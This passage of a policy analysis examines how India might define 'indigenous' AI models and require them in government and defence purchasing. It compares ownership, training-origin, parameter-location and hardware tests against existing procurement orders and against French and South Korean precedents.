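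That income could help fund efficient models of moderate size, but it won't pay for competing with OpenAI. A developer that spent a fifth of its government revenue on computing for its next model would need orders worth ₹9,500 crore to pay for a $200 million training run. That is nearly the whole budget of the IndiaAI Mission, and no plausible set of defence contracts for language models will be that large. To pay for the 2.8 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek needed for V3, at the subsidised price, the developer would need orders worth about ₹91 crore.

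Guaranteeing developers a customer is risky because the customer pays the same for a bad model as for a good one. If a department has to buy an Indian model and only two can do the job, each developer needs to beat only one rival and can ignore foreign models. It might then earn more by hiring people who understand procurement than people who can train models. The department's staff would see the poor results but couldn't switch to a foreign model.

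A contract could reduce this danger by paying partly for results and by providing the expert grading that developers lack. If intelligence analysts graded each summary the model wrote, and the developer could train on the grades inside a secure network, even a small order might improve the model more than a large payment alone would. Without such terms, a requirement to buy Indian models would mostly transfer money to their developers.

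Sarvam's progress in 2026 is some evidence that subsidies can help a developer that faces competition, though it is no evidence about guaranteed orders. By the company's own tests, its model improved a great deal between February and November, but Sarvam signed its agreement with HQ IDS less than four weeks before releasing the update. The improvement must have come from earlier work, which the Mission supported with subsidised chips while Sarvam's customers were free to buy from others.

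Better evidence would come from comparing Indian models with foreign open-weight models of similar size before and after the orders begin. Higher scores for Indian models would not be enough to show that the orders helped, because nearly every developer's scores are rising. If the orders are helping to fund better models, the gap in scores should shrink on tests that the developer did not choose, and private companies and foreign buyers, who don't have to buy Indian, should start choosing the models. If the orders are protecting weak models from competition, government revenue will grow for their developers while the gap stays the same or widens and few other customers appear.

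Whether departments keep Indian models once they are free to switch would also be evidence of how useful the models are. The defence ministry could require Indian models for routine work in some offices and let similar offices choose freely, then let all of them choose after a year. If most of the first group kept the Indian model, it would probably be because the model was useful, though some would keep it to avoid the trouble of switching. The ministry would need to set up the comparison before issuing a general rule, because afterwards no offices would be free to choose.

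## How a rule could define and require Indian models

Officials already call some models "indigenous", but they have not published a test that a purchasing officer could apply. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, used the word in July for all 20 proposals that the Mission supports, including models that were still unfinished. *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), an answer to parliament from his ministry (MeitY), describes sovereign AI as a nation's ability to "independently develop and manage AI technologies", which doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular model may run on a particular computer.

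### Four possible tests

The government could require a model to be owned by an Indian organisation, to be trained from scratch in India, to have its parameters stored on machines in India, or to run on Indian hardware. The table shows the result of each test for five cases, assuming that an Indian office runs the first four models on machines in India.

| Model | Indian ownership | Trained from scratch in India | Parameters in India | Indian hardware |
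|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Sarvam-M, adapted from a Mistral model | Company passes; model doubtful | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Dhir, trained on Google's chips | Pass | Pass only if Google's machines were in India | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese open-weight model | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| US model hosted in India | Fail | Fail | Pass, but the host controls them | Fail |

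No model passes the hardware test today, so a rule that required Indian hardware would ban Sarvam 105B along with ChatGPT. The Mission's own chips come from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, AWS and Google, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Outlook Business' *Govt To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper In A Month* reports that Vaishnaw expects Indian-designed chips in three to four years, at first only for running models.

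If the rule required only that a model's parameters be in India, all of these models would pass, even a Claude model in Amazon's Mumbai data centre. If it required them to be on machines that the government controls, the American model would fail, but the Chinese one would still pass. This stricter rule would prevent most leaks and cut-offs, but it would not help Indian developers.

A rule requiring training from scratch would admit Sarvam 105B but not Sarvam-M. This requirement makes sense if the aim is to build Indian skill or to know what went into a model. Requiring that the training take place in India adds less, since ZenteiQ knows how it built Dhir regardless of where the Google machines it used were located. The test is also hard to enforce. Inspectors could compare a model's parameters with those of published models and read the training logs, but a developer that trained a new model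 on text generated by DeepSeek would still pass.

A rule that defined Indian models by ownership would be closest to the November report, in which an official spoke of "non-Indian companies". But a foreign developer can register a subsidiary in India, and an Indian developer can have foreign shareholders. Sarvam's early investors included the American firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures. Such a rule would need to specify whether it concerns the company's registration, its shareholders or its rights over the model.

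### Ownership tests that India already uses

MeitY wrote such a test for security software in 2019, and the Department of Telecommunications later circulated the text in *Implementation of Public Procurement (Preference to Make in India) Order 2019* (2021). Resellers do not count as local suppliers. To qualify, a company must be registered in India, receive the product's revenue there, own the product's intellectual property, and be free to sell, distribute and modify it without anyone else's consent. Local content must ordinarily be 60 per cent of the product's cost, and royalties to others may not exceed 20 per cent.

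OpenAI's Indian subsidiary would not qualify because it does not own the models. Sarvam 105B should qualify. Sarvam-M is harder to classify, because Mistral's open licence let Sarvam sell, distribute and modify the model without asking or paying. Sarvam therefore had the freedoms that MeitY lists, although Mistral had done most of the training. A company that lightly adapted a Chinese model could claim to qualify for the same reason.

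This order may already apply to some AI. It covers software made to protect computers, and its categories include penetration testing and web application security. A model sold for finding flaws, like the one Soket is planning, would probably fall under it.

The defence ministry has proposed a stricter test, which Sarvam-M would fail, in its draft Defence Acquisition Procedure 2026, the rulebook for buying weapons and other major equipment. Under the draft, a system counts as indigenously designed only if an Indian entity owns the design documents, software source code, architecture and critical technical data, according to the law firm JSA (2026). NDTV's *The Many Firsts In India's New Defence Acquisition Policy* adds that a licence for a foreign design no longer counts unless full ownership comes with it.

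In *Acquisition architecture of defence-industrial autonomy*, Pathak and Dewan of the NFPRC Foundation argue that a fighter assembled in India is not under Indian control if foreigners hold its source code and decide on its upgrades. That is a good reason to reject a hosted American model, but a weaker one to reject Sarvam-M, because Indian engineers can alter it as they please.

The draft's terms also don't fit foundation models well. If "source code" means the parameters, anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it. If it includes the training data and training code, an Indian developer would have to give the army access to material that most developers keep private. The army should insist on that access for work where a hidden trigger would be dangerous, but for translating supply manuals it could settle for the right to run and modify the model on its own machines.

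### What the government could issue

The government has several kinds of instrument to choose from, and they differ a great deal in whom they bind:

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can make exceptions | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry note on AI tools, 2025 | Staff of that ministry's departments | None named in press reports | No penalty reported |
| Make in India purchasing order, 2017 | Central ministries, bodies they control and government companies | The buying department's minister, in writing | Fines; bans on suppliers for up to two years |
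| Defence Acquisition Procedure and import lists | The defence ministry and armed forces, and suppliers through their contracts | The Defence Acquisition Council, led by the defence minister | Contract terms |
| Trusted-source rules for telecom, 2021 | Licensed telecom operators, including private ones | A committee led by the deputy national security adviser decides whom to trust | Licence conditions |

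**An advisory** is the quickest option. In a note dated 29 January 2025, the finance ministry told staff that AI tools and apps on office devices "may be strictly avoided" (Rediff, *Finance ministry bans ChatGPT, DeepSeek on office devices over data risk*, 2025). A joint secretary signed the note (Business Today, *Govt employees asked to stop using AI tools like ChatGPT, DeepSeek*, 2025). It went to five departments with the finance secretary's approval (People Matters, *ChatGPT, DeepSeek banned as Finance Ministry tightens AI security policies*).

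The note did not distinguish between foreign and Indian tools, so read literally, it would also keep Sarvam's chatbot off the ministry's computers. The government could issue the mild version of the November idea, a request to "prioritise" Indian models, in a similar note. Each ministry would probably interpret it in its own way.

**The purchasing order** from DPIIT, the department that promotes Indian industry, classifies suppliers by local content. *Public Procurement (Preference to Make in India), Order 2017* (2024) defines this as the share of an item's price left after subtracting imports, licence fees and royalties paid abroad. A supplier with at least 50 per cent is "Class-I" and one with at least 20 per cent is "Class-II". A supplier below 20 per cent can bid only in a global tender, which needs special approval if the purchase is worth less than ₹200 crore.

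Suppose a department receives two bids, one of ₹1 crore from a Class-II supplier and one of ₹1.2 crore from a Class-I supplier. Because the second bid is within 20 per cent of the first, the Class-I supplier can have the contract if it agrees to do the work for ₹1 crore. For services, DPIIT prescribes this procedure only where the buyer judges bids on price alone, so a department that sensibly scored AI models on quality as well would not have to apply it.

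The formula also produces odd results for AI. In a hypothetical example, an Indian company charges ₹1 crore a year to host a model and spends ₹35 lakh of that on imported chips. Its local content is 65 per cent whether the model is Sarvam's or a free download from China, because the download adds no import cost. DPIIT excludes "rebranded" imports, but it is unclear whether this covers a free file. An Indian reseller that passed ₹85 lakh of the ₹1 crore to an American supplier would have only 15 per cent local content and could not normally bid.

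A government buyer could still get that American model as part of a larger contract. DPIIT uses a weighted average for contracts with several items, so a ₹10 crore project with ₹2 crore of foreign AI and ₹8 crore of Indian work has 80 per cent local content. Purchases under ₹5 lakh are exempt. That limit would cover a year of a paid foreign chatbot for about 20 officials, at $20 a month each.

The difficulty of measuring local content in software is a longstanding complaint. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates found that DPIIT's 2024 revision did not resolve questions about how to calculate it. BSA, which represents large software companies and has an interest in looser rules, says the nature of software makes its local content hard to determine. The telecom department has since asked for views on the same problem in its own version of the order, according to Telecom Live's *PPP-MII Review*.

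MeitY could turn this preference into a requirement without a new law. If the ministry responsible for an item declares that India has enough capacity and competition, only Class-I suppliers may bid to supply it. Such a declaration would be hard to justify for frontier models, which no Indian company makes, but easier for dictation or translation models.

Such a declaration would also make exceptions harder to get. A minister can normally exempt an item by giving written reasons, but not once the responsible ministry has made the declaration. In larger projects that include the item, the department's top civil servant can still relax the rule case by case. Otherwise, a requirement that is too broad could leave an office without a legal way to buy the better tool.

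Indian Defense News' *'All Being Processed At Highest Levels'* (2026) reports that the defence secretary expected final approval of a new **defence purchasing** procedure before the end of the year. The 2020 version still applied in November, according to Business Standard's *Buying arms faster* (2026). The new draft raises the minimum Indian content in the most favoured category from 50 to 60 per cent, and JSA notes that even foreign suppliers selling under the global category would need 30 per cent.

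The ministry has said it will add a procedure for aerospace systems later, according to ThePrint's *India's draft DAP 2026 doesn't address old problems of defence purchase process* (2026). One of the two sectors named in November may therefore have to wait for its rules.

The procedure covers capital purchases, such as aircraft and command systems. The ministry would more likely pay for a yearly subscription to a hosted model from the running-cost budget, which has a separate manual. According to Business Standard's *Rajnath Singh unveils DFPDS-2026, boosts defence procurement to ₹1.25 trn*, the ministry revised that manual in October 2025 and has since given commanders more power to spend from this budget. The ministry would have to change both sets of rules to keep foreign models out.

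The import lists are a blunter tool. Between 2020 and 2023 the ministry published five, covering 509 kinds of military equipment, and set dates after which the forces must buy each item from Indian sources. Officials could add foundation models to a sixth list. But the lists work best for things that someone has to buy and ship, and a soldier can download an open-weight model for free.

**The telecom rules**, by contrast, have allowed operators since June 2021 to connect new equipment only if it comes from sources the government has designated as trusted. Operators did not have to remove equipment they already had. Foreign suppliers can qualify, and Nokia and Ericsson still equip Indian networks, but Chinese suppliers have in practice struggled to win approval.

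An AI version could approve a French model and reject a Chinese one, which none of the local-content rules can do. It could also bind private companies. However, a committee cannot check a model for hidden behaviour as reliably as it can inspect a radio unit and trace its parts, so it would mostly be judging the developer and the developer's government.

### A list of approved models

In October the government announced another instrument, which might be the easiest to use. Vaishnaw said the government would approve a panel of companies and only these could bid for AI projects in central and state departments, according to Aryan's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* instead describes a panel of AI models for official use.

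With a panel of approved models, MeitY could require domestic ones in some offices by listing only Indian models for those offices. Approving companies instead would leave each company free to build its product on any model.

An existing panel of suppliers suggests that nationality has not been decisive so far. The National e-Governance Division, which is also working with Anthropic, chose the panel's six firms to supply AI services to government. They include the Indian arms of Japan's NEC and the American company Kyndryl. NDTV Profit's *Govt Gears Up For AI Rollout Across Ministries* reports that Fractal, which the IndiaAI Mission supports as a model developer, bid and was not selected.

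Departments can hire these firms without a separate tender for each project, according to Asianet Newsable's *Govt empanels 6 tech firms, including TCS, to boost AI adoption*. The arrangement lasts two years, and the government may extend it by one. Skipping separate tenders is convenient, so departments might use the panel even where nobody could compel them to.

### The consultation paper and the sector regulators

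MeitY's delayed consultation paper on AI is unlikely to settle any of this. The ministry has been revising it to cover recent developments in advanced models and encryption. Officials told Hindustan Times that it would set out general principles and leave detailed rules to each sector's regulator. NDTV reports that after internal vetting, the paper has to go to other ministries and then to the public before the government starts drafting legislation. Vaishnaw says in Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* that the risks now justify a law, but he gives no date for a bill.

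The government can restrict its own purchases without waiting for this law. DPIIT issued its order under existing financial rules, and the finance ministry needed only a note. The paper matters more for private companies in critical sectors, and for testing. Officials told NDTV they were considering standards for testing AI systems and an AI safety institute, either of which could help departments check a supplier's claims.

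Sector regulators can bind private companies through licences and regulations, but so far their AI rules govern how companies handle AI. The telecom regulator's draft would require operators to adopt board-approved AI policies and report serious incidents, according to Free Press Journal. The securities regulator requires investment advisers to tell clients how far they use AI. Neither rule, as reported, requires an Indian model. Defence has no comparable outside regulator, so the defence ministry would have to write its own rules.

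### States and private contractors

The official quoted in November mentioned state departments, which a central request would not automatically bind. DPIIT's order covers central bodies. At least nine states, including Karnataka and Tamil Nadu, have their own procurement laws, according to Chambers' *Public Procurement 2026* (2026). A state can choose to follow the centre, and the Delhi Finance Department has forwarded DPIIT's order to its local bodies.

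The centre can also go beyond a request. In July 2020, it restricted bidders from countries that share a land border with India, mainly affecting China, and invoked Article 257 of the Constitution to extend the restriction to state purchases. That article lets the centre direct a state not to impede the centre's own powers. Such a direction would be easier to justify for national defence than for a state's property-tax website.

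An advisory to the defence ministry would not stop a private aerospace contractor from using Claude in its own office, but a clause in the company's contract could. Under MeitY's order on security software, the preference applies only to the value of the software when it is part of a larger project. A similar AI rule could cover the model in a finished command system but let the contractor's engineers use whichever models they like in their own work.

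### Earlier switches to Indian technology

India has replaced foreign technology in government before, and the public results say more about scale than about quality.

In 2023 the defence ministry began replacing Windows on its internet-connected computers with Maya, an operating system that Indian government agencies had built on Ubuntu, a free system from the British company Canonical. The ministry does not appear to have published figures on cost, failures or successful attacks before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether it made the computers safer. But Maya is an important precedent for defining an Indian model, because the ministry treated an adapted foreign open-source product as Indian. Sarvam also made Sarvam-M by adapting a foreign open-source model.

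By late 2025 the government had moved about 1.2 million email accounts to a platform from Zoho, a company based in Chennai. The move shows that an Indian supplier can serve the central government at scale. It is weaker evidence that the government can give up foreign technology, because a government agency had run the previous system.

The most demanding project was the 4G network of BSNL, the state telecom operator, which used Indian equipment and software from Tata Consultancy Services, Tejas Networks and a government research centre. The network opened in September 2025 with about 97,500 sites, so the technology worked at a national scale, but Jio, a private operator, had launched 4G across India nine years earlier. The decision to wait for Indian equipment contributed to the delay, as did BSNL's finances and a cancelled tender. Delay may matter more for AI, because a late phone network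 can still carry calls, while a model even two years behind may be of little use against attackers who have current ones.

Buyers and suppliers can also get around such rules. In March 2021, fifteen months after its order on security software, MeitY wrote to every ministry because Indian companies were complaining that buyers still excluded them. Some tenders required a minimum turnover or a good position in rankings by Gartner, an American research firm. Defence suppliers largely reported their own Indian content under the 2020 procedure, and the defence ministry often could not verify it because audits were not rigorous, according to Outlook Business' *Decoding the Draft Defence Acquisition Policy*. An AI rule would be even easier to evade, because a user who sees only the answers can't easily tell which model wrote them.

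### France and South Korea

France has favoured a domestic model in defence but is not publicly known to have banned others. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral that gives all the services access to the company's models on infrastructure under French control. The agreement resembles Sarvam's with HQ IDS, except that Mistral was already selling its models to companies around the world. France has not favoured domestic suppliers consistently across government. A month before the Mistral announcement, its domestic intelligence agency renewed its contract with Palantir for three years.

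South Korea has had to decide what a domestic model is. In 2025 its government chose five teams to compete for support in building national foundation models, on condition that they trained the parameters themselves from scratch. In January 2026 it dropped the team led by Naver, the country's largest internet company. Naver had trained its own language model but used a component from Alibaba's Qwen to process images. The company argued that this was a normal engineering choice and that it could replace the component.

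The Korean decision was correct under a strict reading of "from scratch". If India applied the same reading to government purchases, it could disqualify a useful model because of one replaceable component. The strict reading makes more sense as a condition for a research subsidy, where the purpose is to learn how to build every part, than as a purchasing requirement for an office that needs to read scanned documents.

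South Korea's defence ministry blocked DeepSeek on its internet-connected computers in February 2025. Inc42's *Finance Ministry Asks Employees To Not Use ChatGPT, DeepSeek* reports that Australia, Italy and Taiwan had also restricted it. A ban on one named service is much easier to write than a definition of a domestic model, and an administrator can enforce it by blocking the service's address. But the ban doesn't cover copies of the same model that another company hosts under a different name.

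### Foreign models inside ordinary software

A department could comply with a ban on ChatGPT and still use American models, because Microsoft has built its Copilot assistant into Windows and Word, and Google has built Gemini into Gmail. An official who clicks "summarise" on an email may be sending it to a foreign frontier model without having chosen one. The models behind these tools can also change without a new purchase. Copilot relied on OpenAI's models at first, and Microsoft added Anthropic's to parts of it in September 2025.

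Air-gapped computers largely avoid the problem, but officials write letters and arrange meetings on connected machines. Administrators can switch off many of these features, but they have to know the features exist and check again after each update. An Indian-made application may also pass its users' requests to a foreign model, and a buyer can't tell by looking at the screen.

Coding tools are harder for a rule to cover. Tata Consultancy Services, which has agreed to give Claude to many of its employees, is also on the government's panel of AI suppliers. If one of its programmers used Claude to write part of a stores-management system for the army, the finished system would contain no model and would keep working if access to Claude were cut off. But the programmer might have shown Claude details of the army's requirements, and Claude might have introduced a flaw. It is unclear whether an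 instruction to "completely avoid using" foreign frontier models would cover such use. If it did, many Indian software companies would have to run separate teams with different tools for government work, and would presumably charge for it.

A narrower rule could forbid contractors from giving secret material to a hosted model, make them disclose any AI tools they used, and require the same security tests for code whether a person or a model wrote it. CERT-In published guidelines in July 2025 that would help with the disclosure. They cover an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models, data and other components in a product. If the defence ministry required this list for every product, including office software, it would learn which foreign models it was already using. It could then block unlisted services on its own network, but it would still have to rely on audits and contract penalties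 for contractors' laptops.
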